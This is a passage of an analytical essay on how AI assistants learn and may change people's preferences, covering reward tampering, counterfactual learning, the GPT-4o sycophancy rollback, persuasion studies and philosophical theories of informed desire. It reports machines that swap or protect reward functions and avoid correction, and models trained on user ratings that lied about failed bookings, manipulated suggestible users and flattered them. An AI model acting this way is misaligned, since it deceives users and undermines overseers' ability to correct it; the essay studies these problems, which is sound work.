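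Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards a win for the side it plays. Before the toss, the machine can choose to swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White's and black's victories each remain the goal with probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the machine will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

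Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a machine can't expect honest evidence to move its beliefs in a direction it has chosen. The converse holds only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and so the same optimal behaviour, if one allows enough possible environments. The construction may need strange reward functions. For the middle row of the table, it uses 1.5 times the banker's function minus 0.5 times the doctor's if both parents would say banker, and an equal mixture of the two if they would disagree.

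Uninfluenceable learning therefore guarantees that the reward function depends on something outside the machine's control, but that thing need not be what the person wants. For example, a process that chose Alice's reward function by the phase of the moon would be uninfluenceable.

### What the remedy presupposes

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell a machine to maximise the reward function that somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The machine can write its own function and put that in the envelope. If we instead tell it to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if we had never turned it on, writing its own gains it nothing. In the general method, the machine maximises the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy.

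They tested this in a small simulated grid, with money one square above the starting point and a stethoscope one square below. The father was one square to the left and the mother two to the right, and the agent lost 0.1 points for each step. The ordinary agent learned from the first parent it reached, and remained uncertain if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so it pursued whichever career she would have recommended.

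| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its score as it sees it | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

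In the top row, the ordinary agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it can already predict. In the second row, it avoids a question for the same reason.

The mother's answer is correct here only because the researchers chose a default policy that leads to her. If the default had led to the father, his answer would have been correct. For Alice, the default might be an assistant that takes her orders for a month without comment and then asks about her tastes, or one that begins with her health. Most reasonable defaults will reveal her view if it is settled. Otherwise, the default may determine what the assistant learns, and the designer would then have the influence instead of the machine.

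Even an innocent question can change the preference it is meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. An assistant that asks Alice to choose between soup and salad may therefore create part of the preference it records. A counterfactual agent could predict her choice without asking, but it would still be predicting what Alice would choose if the default policy had questioned her.

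The remedy can also ignore good reasons for changing one's mind. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a counterfactual agent may disregard a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. Suppose the assistant books Alice a medical check-up, which reveals high blood pressure, and she asks for less salt. If she would never have had the check-up under the default policy, the assistant may keep ordering the food she would have wanted had she not known about her blood pressure.

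Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Scoring plans by the present reward function

Designers can instead leave the reward function open to correction and remove the benefit of tampering with it. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that a machine should evaluate its possible futures with the reward function it has now. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function stored in the machine at time $t$, and $S_t$ the state of the world. A machine planning at time $k$ would then maximise

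$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

Rewriting tomorrow's reward function no longer adds to today's total. But the machine may still have a reason to protect its present function, because a different one would make it act differently later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* illustrates this with a machine that should collect diamonds but starts with a function that rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function. The machine can also reach switches that change the rewards.

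| How the machine plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will receive, whatever function produces them | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function, and foresees how a new one would change its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function, and plans as if it would always act on it | Leaves the switches alone, accepts correction and collects diamonds |

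The third design looks best here, but a machine that doesn't resist correction won't protect its reward function from accidents either. The result also assumes that the stored function affects the world only through the machine's actions. That assumption fails if people can read the function and respond to it, for example by cooperating only with machines that have certain goals.

A more serious limitation is that this method protects the function stored in the machine but not Alice's tastes, which are outside it. A function that scores meals by her enjoyment at the time still rewards making her easier to please, and one that scores them by her January tastes still risks lock-in. Evaluating plans by the present function doesn't help the designer choose which of the two to store.

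In an assistance game, the machine has no reason to rewrite the reward function, because the function is a fact about the person that the machine is trying to learn. But the designer still has to supply the planner, and the usual choice, Boltzmann noise, doesn't account for answers that the machine has distorted. If the machine wore Alice down until she agreed to a burger, it might count her agreement as an ordinary choice.

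### What is known about real systems and users

The evidence that training can produce manipulative behaviour is stronger than the evidence that such behaviour changes what people want. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of manipulation produced by training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered 28 scenarios and started from about 128,000 prompts.

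In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward this, even when they were only 2 percent of users, while behaving properly with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, often showed no change.

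The attempted remedies had mixed results. In the therapy conversations, adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

Other language models played the users, following rules the researchers had written, so the study can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour or whether it would change them. But it shows that ordinary training can find and exploit a small group of suggestible raters. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about the danger of long horizons.

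A related problem soon appeared in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions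 with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that users' approval can reward behaviour the developer considers harmful, but it doesn't report whether the update changed what users wanted. The ratings don't show this either, because people who already enjoyed flattery would have given the same ones.

Suppose Alice starts giving a thumbs-up to burgers after a month with her AI assistant. Her beliefs may have changed, because the assistant falsely told her that burgers are healthier than she thought. Only her answers may have changed, because the assistant phrases its questions so that a thumbs-down seems rude. Or her preferences may have changed, so that she now cares less about her health. Correcting the false claim should undo the first change, and asking her in neutral words should undo the second. If she still chooses burgers after both, a change in preferences becomes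 more plausible.

Recent experiments with people don't cleanly separate changes in belief from changes in preference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models. The conversations changed how much people agreed with political statements, and models were especially persuasive when their replies contained a lot of information. This suggests that much of the shift came from changed beliefs, although agreeing more with a policy may also mean caring more about its aims.

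*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) came closer to measuring what people want. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Their reduced willingness to repair the relationship might be a changed preference, but it might also follow from the belief that the other person was to blame. A single conversation can't show whether someone's values have changed permanently.

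A study of social media used a more direct measure. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment before the 2018 US election in which some people gave up Facebook, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The original study, by Allcott and colleagues, also found that these people afterwards put a lower price on access to Facebook. Because they were making a choice with money at stake, this result is harder to dismiss as a change only in what they said, though they may have just discovered that they didn't miss Facebook. Researchers could use similar measures, with a long follow-up, to study AI assistants.

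### When is a change acceptable?

Even a proven change in preferences might be welcome, so designers also need a way to judge changes. One test is whether the person approves afterwards. This test goes back to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 work on nudges, and it works well for many ordinary nudges, such as a reminder to take medicine. But a nudge that changes the person judging it can also pass, as soothing Alice's worries would.

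Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that the test is ambiguous when people would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or when a nudge creates the preferences they use to judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, make a similar point about life-changing experiences, where people might be happy either way. They suggest that facts about welfare may sometimes settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether the alternatives are comparable.

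Carroll and colleagues took a stricter test from Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), which requires a person to approve of a change both before and after it happens. This test would protect January Alice, but it would also forbid some changes that seem fine. For example, a man who despises his new neighbours might refuse any help to get over it, and later be glad that a friend kept inviting him to dinner with them.

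The test can also fail when an assistant works in small steps. Suppose Alice's concern for her health starts at 10 points. At every level, she would welcome losing one point, both before and after the change, but would refuse to lose more than three. Ten small nudges could each pass the test and together remove all her concern. Applying the test to the whole plan would prevent this, but the assistant would need to foresee the nudges' combined effect.

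Nora Ammann, in a 2023 series of posts on what she calls the value change problem, judges a change in values by how it happens, and considers it more legitimate the more the person determines it themselves. This explains why cooking lessons that Alice signs up for seem better than a campaign of reassurance she doesn't notice. But caring for a dying parent may make someone gentler even though they didn't seek or direct the change, and nothing seems wrong with that. A good process also doesn't guarantee a good result, since someone may reason their way freely into a cruel ideology.

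The process test seems the most useful of the three for an assistant, because designers can check whether the assistant lied, hid its aims or made a change hard to reverse. These checks can still miss selective honesty. An assistant that picks the one true remark in a thousand most likely to sway Alice has not lied to her, but it is responsible for much of the resulting change in her preferences.

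### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Constructive Alignment, which Kanwal and Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026 and posted online in July, combines several of these ideas. Its limits on how a system may change someone include inner coherence, reflective endorsement, bounded influence, epistemic integrity and empowerment.

Bounded influence compares the person's average preference state under the system's policy π with the average under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. If *d* measures the distance between the two, the limits are

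$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_t\Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for every } t.$$

Suppose θ is just Alice's concern for her health, which would stay at 10 for 100 days under the baseline. A lasting fall to 9 on the first day uses 100 units of the budget *B*, while the same fall on day 91 uses only 10. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline, so Alice's concern could change by the whole permitted amount in one day.

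Comparing averages also misses some changes. A policy that is equally likely to raise Alice's concern to 14 or lower it to 6 leaves the average at 10 and uses none of the budget, although it is certain to change her a great deal. The chess machine used a similar loophole when it swapped its goals without changing their average. Averaging each possible outcome's distance from the baseline would detect the change to Alice.

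Epistemic integrity forbids actions that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would rule out persuading Alice with false claims about burgers, but not with a biased selection of true ones. Empowerment means keeping a person's options open when the system is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for it.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. It leaves open how to measure preferences, how strict the limits should be and which baseline to use. For a tutoring system, the right baseline might be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone's present course involves addiction or discrimination, because preserving that course could prolong the harm.

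A system could also influence some of these limits. It has to estimate Alice's preferences and beliefs from what she says and does, so an assistant that changed how she answers could appear to have left her preferences unchanged. Reflective endorsement is even easier to influence, as Bob's conversion showed. If designers asked Alice how much influence she was willing to accept, an assistant could increase the amount it was allowed by making her more trusting. Limiting its influence on her trust would require another meta-preference.

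Designers could avoid this by fixing the limits in advance. Kanwal and Tran call the limits meta-preferences, but they would then be the designers' preferences about how Alice may change, and would need a justification she could accept. Designers could also withhold the system from a random selection of willing users and measure how their preferences develop. As long as the two groups didn't influence each other, this would show how people like Alice change on average without the system, though not how Alice herself would have changed.

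## Can settled preferences be constructed for a person who lacks them?

Designers can construct settled preferences for Alice, but they have to make choices that her existing preferences don't determine. They could work out what she would want if she knew more, or combine the many small preferences she already has into one function. Or they could write rules for how an assistant should treat her instead of building a single function. These approaches all help when Alice is misinformed or hasn't thought something through, but they help much less when January Alice and June Alice both know the facts and still want different things.

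### What she would want if she knew more

A thirsty person who wants to drink from a glass will stop wanting to if they learn that it contains poison. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) uses this example to show that information often improves our desires. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy. Such cases make it appealing to define what is good for people as what they would want if they knew the relevant facts.

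The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a moral theory of this kind in 1952. He imagined an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no personal stake in the outcome and is otherwise a normal person. On his view, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. Because the observer is nobody in particular, the theory suits moral questions better than questions about Alice's own good. Richard Brandt's test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) applies to an individual's desires, which are rational if they would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. If Alice pictured the effects on her arteries every time she wanted a burger and still wanted burgers, her desire would count as rational.

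In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, suggested a similar goal, coherent extrapolated volition, for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. One could apply the same method to a single person by extrapolating January Alice and June Alice separately and acting on whatever both would want.

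If June Alice has false beliefs, correcting them may make her preferences match January Alice's again. But she may know the risks as well as January Alice did and care less about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this genuine value change, and points out that neither set of preferences is then better informed.

David Enoch raised a more basic doubt in 2005, which a commenter quotes under *Against utilitarianism*, a post about objections to these theories. We make sure a watch has a fresh battery because we want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't be a fault. So if Alice's desires determine what is good for her, it is hard to see why we should correct them. One answer is that information corrects her beliefs about the thing she wants, not the desire itself. The thirsty person wanted water,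 and the glass didn't contain any. This seems right, but it justifies only removing factual mistakes, not making Alice more patient or noble before we ask her what she wants.

### Would the better-informed Alice speak for her?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view" from which someone could survey all the lives open to them. She argues that a person who reached it might have no authority over the person who hadn't. Norlin (1995) sets out this argument in a review. Applied to Alice, it goes like this:

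1. What is good for Alice must connect with what she cares about.
2. To understand all her possible lives, her ideal advisor must be able to feel what she would feel in each of them.
3. Some of those lives require emotional capacities that Alice doesn't have.
4. The advisor therefore has capacities that Alice lacks, and probably cares about different things.
5. So Alice may have no reason to care what the advisor wants for her.

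In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathise with the friends to understand how this hurts them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change anyone's tastes, so one person can try both and compare. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity develops some sensibilities and stifles others. Fully appreciating each life requires being a certain sort of person, and an advisor who could become both sorts would have no stable character of her own from which to prefer one life to the other.

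Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable because of problems with how the advisor would get her information. She could read a report on each life, but a report may leave out what the life is like to live, as Paul argued about parenthood. If she lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, her memory of a luxurious life would change how a simple one felt, so she wouldn't learn what the simple life is like for someone who has known nothing else. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would judge each from a different point of view, and none of her judgements would have authority over the others if they conflicted. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these theories remove help to shape our capacity to value things at all.

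If the advisor does remember her earlier lives, the order in which she lives them may also change her conclusion. Suppose that Alice starts out neutral between salad and burgers, and that she will experience a year of healthy eating and a year of carefree eating. Each experience shifts her by two points in its own direction if she comes to it undecided, but by only one point if she already leans the other way:

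| Order | After the first year | After the second year | She ends up preferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, then carefree | 2 towards salad | 1 towards salad | Salad |
| Carefree, then healthy | 2 towards burgers | 1 towards burgers | Burgers |

Alice has the same two experiences in both rows, but in a different order. Order needn't affect beliefs, because Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities whatever order the evidence arrives in. There is no comparable rule for how experiences ought to change what we want. A designer could average over the two orders, but that leaves Alice exactly neutral, as she was at the start.

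Extrapolation can also go wrong through many small steps that each look like an improvement. In a post called *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong imagined that he wished to be more altruistic and changed through a series of new versions of himself, each approved of by the one before. The first new version extends his concern to animals, the next to all living things, and a later one to every object. The last version notices that living things damage rocks and decides to destroy all life, which would appall the original Armstrong.

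### An advisor instead of a replacement

Peter Railton's 1986 theory avoids part of Rosati's objection. For Railton, what is good for Alice is what a fully informed Alice would want the actual Alice to want, given her actual circumstances. An informed Alice who loves chocolate would know that the actual Alice hates it, and would tell her to order something else. The informed Alice can therefore have different tastes without imposing them on the actual Alice.

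Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this limits what the advisor can recommend, because she can't want Alice to want something that it would be irrational for Alice to want. That depends on how Alice could come to want it, and therefore on what the advisor could reliably tell her. Perhaps only someone who has lived both lives can see why giving up burgers is worthwhile. The advisor then couldn't pass that reason on to Alice, and so couldn't reasonably want her to act on it.

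Railton's reply deals well with differences in taste, but the advisor still has to compare lives that one mind may be unable to grasp together. She also needs to know which Alice she is advising, because good advice may differ between them. She might recommend encouragement to eat well for January Alice, but tell June Alice, who is now content, not to worry.

In a more modest version, the question is only what Alice would want with the information she could take in. Norlin notes that the objections target full information, and that Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is calm and aware of the information available. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* argues that Sobel's argument proves too much if it requires an advisor who never errs, since no way of making decisions meets that standard. The post also describes a 2006 thesis in which Stephen Campbell defends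 rough comparisons of lives on the grounds that people manage with rough comparisons of ice cream. One of Gwern's readers adds that if some informed versions of a person would choose one life and some another, we can accept that neither life is better for that person.

Rosati also complains that these theories identify people with their current motives and so can't address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by counting people's ideals for themselves among their motives. On this view, Alice's informed self starts with her wish to be someone who likes salad as well as her taste for burgers.

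I think the modest version is the most useful, partly because an assistant can carry it out instead of simulating it. It can tell Alice what is known about her diet, wait until she isn't hungry and then ask her. This should remove many accidental conflicts between her selves. The remaining conflicts are real disagreements, which the informed-desire theories have no further way to resolve.

### Building one function from many small preferences

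Armstrong's 2019 research agenda takes the opposite approach, keeping as much of a person's messy preferences as possible. He explained it in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). People who want consistent values often aim for reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's preferences and meta-preferences all agree. Armstrong thinks this is too easy to reach by discarding preferences, since someone who cared about nothing at all would be in perfect equilibrium. He would prefer an inelegant utility function that preserves most of what a person cares about.

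He starts with partial preferences, each of which compares situations in a small mental model that leaves out almost everything else. Someone going to the cinema may prefer to bring a friend, in a model that contains only the film, themselves and the friend. Alice might have one model in which burgers taste better than salad, another in which her doctor looks at her blood pressure, and a third in which she eats with her colleagues. Her preferences in these models conflict only when something brings the models together.

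By locating preferences in these models, Armstrong goes beyond behaviour and so avoids the theorem that behaviour is compatible with every reward function. He acknowledges that this is an assumption and not a discovery. The rest of the method works roughly as follows:

1. Find Alice's partial preferences, and how strongly she holds each one. Where she isn't currently thinking about a subject, ask a short hypothetical question, because a long one could create the preference it was meant to reveal.
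2. Group similar preferences together and extend them to situations she hasn't considered, giving less weight to preferences about very strange situations.
3. Use her meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. A weak meta-preference doesn't automatically defeat a strong desire.
4. Put the preferences on a common scale and combine them into one utility function for Alice at around that time.

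Each step has a default rule for when Alice has no view of her own, so the method always produces an answer. Her meta-preferences can override many of these defaults, including some of the rules for combining preferences.

Armstrong considers extending preferences to new situations the hardest step. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he gives the example of a dubious politician who wins an election and then starts to behave like an authoritarian. People think they should resist tyranny and put up with democratic defeat. This case resembles both, and many people will have no preference that covers it.

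Armstrong worked through the method in *Full toy model for preference learning*, using an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot wants the objects in the right bins and dislikes objects moving along the conveyor belt. But it has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which is strong enough to eliminate its preferences about the belt.

Before that correction, the calculation gives some positions on the belt a positive score, although the robot regards every move along the belt as bad. This happens because the robot has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one on the floor, and the default fills this gap by giving both groups of situations the same average value. Armstrong himself finds the numbers odd. When purple cubes arrive later, the robot's existing preferences don't determine whether to ignore them, treat them as partly red or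 sort them into a bin of their own. Alice's assistant would have the same problem the first time the canteen served a salad with fried chicken on top.

### Preferences about who to be

Some of Alice's preferences are about herself, such as wanting to be a loyal friend or a disciplined eater. Armstrong calls these identity preferences and treats them as more fragile than preferences about the world. By default, he adds up preferences about the world, but he combines identity preferences with a smoothed minimum, which gives most weight to the least satisfied ones.

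Suppose Alice could become someone who scores 10 for loyalty and 0 for discipline, or someone who scores 4 for each. The first person has the higher total, 10 to 8, but the second has the higher minimum, 4 to 0. Ranking the options by their minimum protects Alice from losing one part of who she wants to be in exchange for a large gain in another. Armstrong accepts that identity preferences may not capture everything people mean by identity, and that people also value growth, which a fixed function may not allow.

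The robot example has a smaller version of Alice's problem with time. When a second robot shares the room, the first robot initially cares equally about what each of them achieves, so the right function is a sum. Halfway through, it wants to have achieved at least as much as the other, so the right function is closer to a minimum. Armstrong's method needs either a meta-preference or a default rule to decide whether the earlier or the later answer counts. If Alice has no settled meta-preference about this, the designer's default would decide whether her January or June answer counts.

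### Two orders of combination

The order of the steps can also change the result. Suppose Alice's taste for burgers has a weight of 5 and her concern for health a weight of 3. She has two meta-preferences. The first is that her concern for health should have 3 more weight than it does. The second is that when two of her wants conflict, the weaker one should have no weight, because she hates feeling torn.

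| Procedure | Taste, for the burger | Health, for the salad | Lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore both meta-preferences | 5 | 3 | Burger |
| Raise health, then remove the weaker want | 0 | 6 | Salad |
| Remove the weaker want, then raise health | 5 | 3 | Burger |

In the middle row, health rises to 6, so taste is weaker and drops out. In the bottom row, health drops out first, and the extra three points only bring it back to where it was. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because each order produces the same lunch as before.

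Armstrong requires a meta-preference to concern only lower-level preferences, but this rule doesn't determine which of Alice's two meta-preferences to apply first, because both are about her first-level wants. A designer could combine them by calculating both changes from the original weights. Health then gains three points and loses three, so Alice gets a burger. The designer could also ask Alice which order she prefers, but very few people have an opinion about that.

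Armstrong replies that the method needs to be adequate, not uniquely correct. He expects many reasonable versions to avoid disaster, because they will all include the preferences people hold most strongly. A function that gave weight to everything Alice cares about would be unlikely to recommend poisoning her, whatever the order of the steps. This reply is persuasive about catastrophes, but soothing Alice's worries and encouraging good habits would give her quite different lives, and both might count as adequate.

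The method also produces a function for a single time, so it would give January Alice and June Alice different functions. Armstrong considers averaging over a period. A short period gives too much weight to passing urges, while a long one leaves more room for manipulation or drift. He wants a utility function partly because it is stable and so wouldn't change further in ways nobody controls, but for Alice that stability could mean reward lock-in.

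Alice might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if an AI told people what they really prefer, they would almost inevitably disagree. He suggests involving them in the construction, and says that designers who were confident that the function was safe might even want the AI to shift people's preferences subtly towards it. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less.

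In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner likes the outline more than most such proposals, but he trusts the method less with each added level of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if a machine took them literally. He also thinks the outline has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing such parts, and large models that learned their own features then did better.

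The agenda seems to have remained a plan that was never tried on a real person. Armstrong followed it in 2019 with the example of the imaginary robot and a condensed summary, and *A possible preference algorithm* referred back to the example in 2021. In 2022 he co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on how machines should extend concepts to new situations, which is close to the step he had considered hardest.

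### Norms for an assistant

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, as a good doctor or accountant does. These norms would replace a person's preferences as the designers' target. They still see a place for reward functions in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality. But a function learned in one context is unlikely to work across a whole life.

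They argue that RLHF already does something like this, although people describe it differently. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it, so their answers are evidence about a standard. On this view, the training was never meant to recover a true reward function from the raters' heads, so nobody needs to find one.

To decide how a general-purpose AI assistant should behave, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest looking at what makes someone a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or carry conclusions from one context into another without reason. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and doesn't claim to know which is best. It pays attention to the values behind a request and lets them develop without manipulating them. It also refuses to help the person harm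 others.

These norms give useful guidance about Alice. The assistant shouldn't secretly soothe her worries, even if that would make her content. When she orders fast food in June, it should probably remind her of what she asked for in January and find out whether she has changed her mind or is just having a bad day. It doesn't need a common scale for comparing her January and June preferences, or a prediction of what she will want in December. A norm against misleading people also lets it treat Bob and Diana differently.

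But suppose Alice replies that she remembers her instruction, has thought about it and still wants the burger. The norm of respecting her autonomy supports ordering it. The norm of attending to the values behind her requests might support refusing, if those values are still the ones she had in January. The assistant may let her values change only in acceptable ways, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to specify those ways.

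A more specific norm could settle the matter, and some institutions already have one. In Britain, people who gamble too much can bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, one year or five years, and they can't cancel early. This rule gives priority to the earlier self. European Union law gives people who buy most goods online 14 days to change their minds, which gives priority to the later self. Neither rule depends on a theory of personal identity or a claim about anyone's true preferences. Each rests on a judgement about when people choose badly, namely during a craving or under pressure from a seller.

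Whoever chooses these rules still decides whose preferences count, but does so in advance and for a whole class of cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms and arrive at ones that no one could reasonably reject. They argue that people can agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. This seems right, since people who disagree about how much health matters may still agree that an assistant shouldn't lie. Public rules also let Alice read them, complain about them and choose an assistant with different ones.

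The difficulty returns when the negotiators' own preferences change. People in January's frame of mind will probably write rules that make earlier instructions binding, while people in June's frame of mind will probably make instructions easy to revoke. Companies that sell food or assistants also have preferences, and they may have more influence over the result than either Alice.

When actual negotiation is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept norms that people *would* agree to. This brings back the idealised self as a party to an imaginary contract. Murphy compares Rosati's objection to Dworkin's doubt about whether imaginary contracts can bind real people. If the Alice who would agree to a rule differs enough from the Alice who has to live with it, it is again unclear why the first Alice's agreement should count.

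They also say that when people can't agree, each can use their own system if it has little effect on anyone else. This works for two colleagues who want different things from a lunch assistant, but not for January Alice and June Alice, because they share one body and what one eats affects the other's health.

A designer could give both January Alice and June Alice a say by making the January instruction expire after a fixed period unless Alice renews it. June Alice would already have had a chance to drop the instruction if the period were three months, but it would still bind her if the period were a year. Alice could choose the length herself when she sets up the assistant, but that would leave the choice to January Alice.
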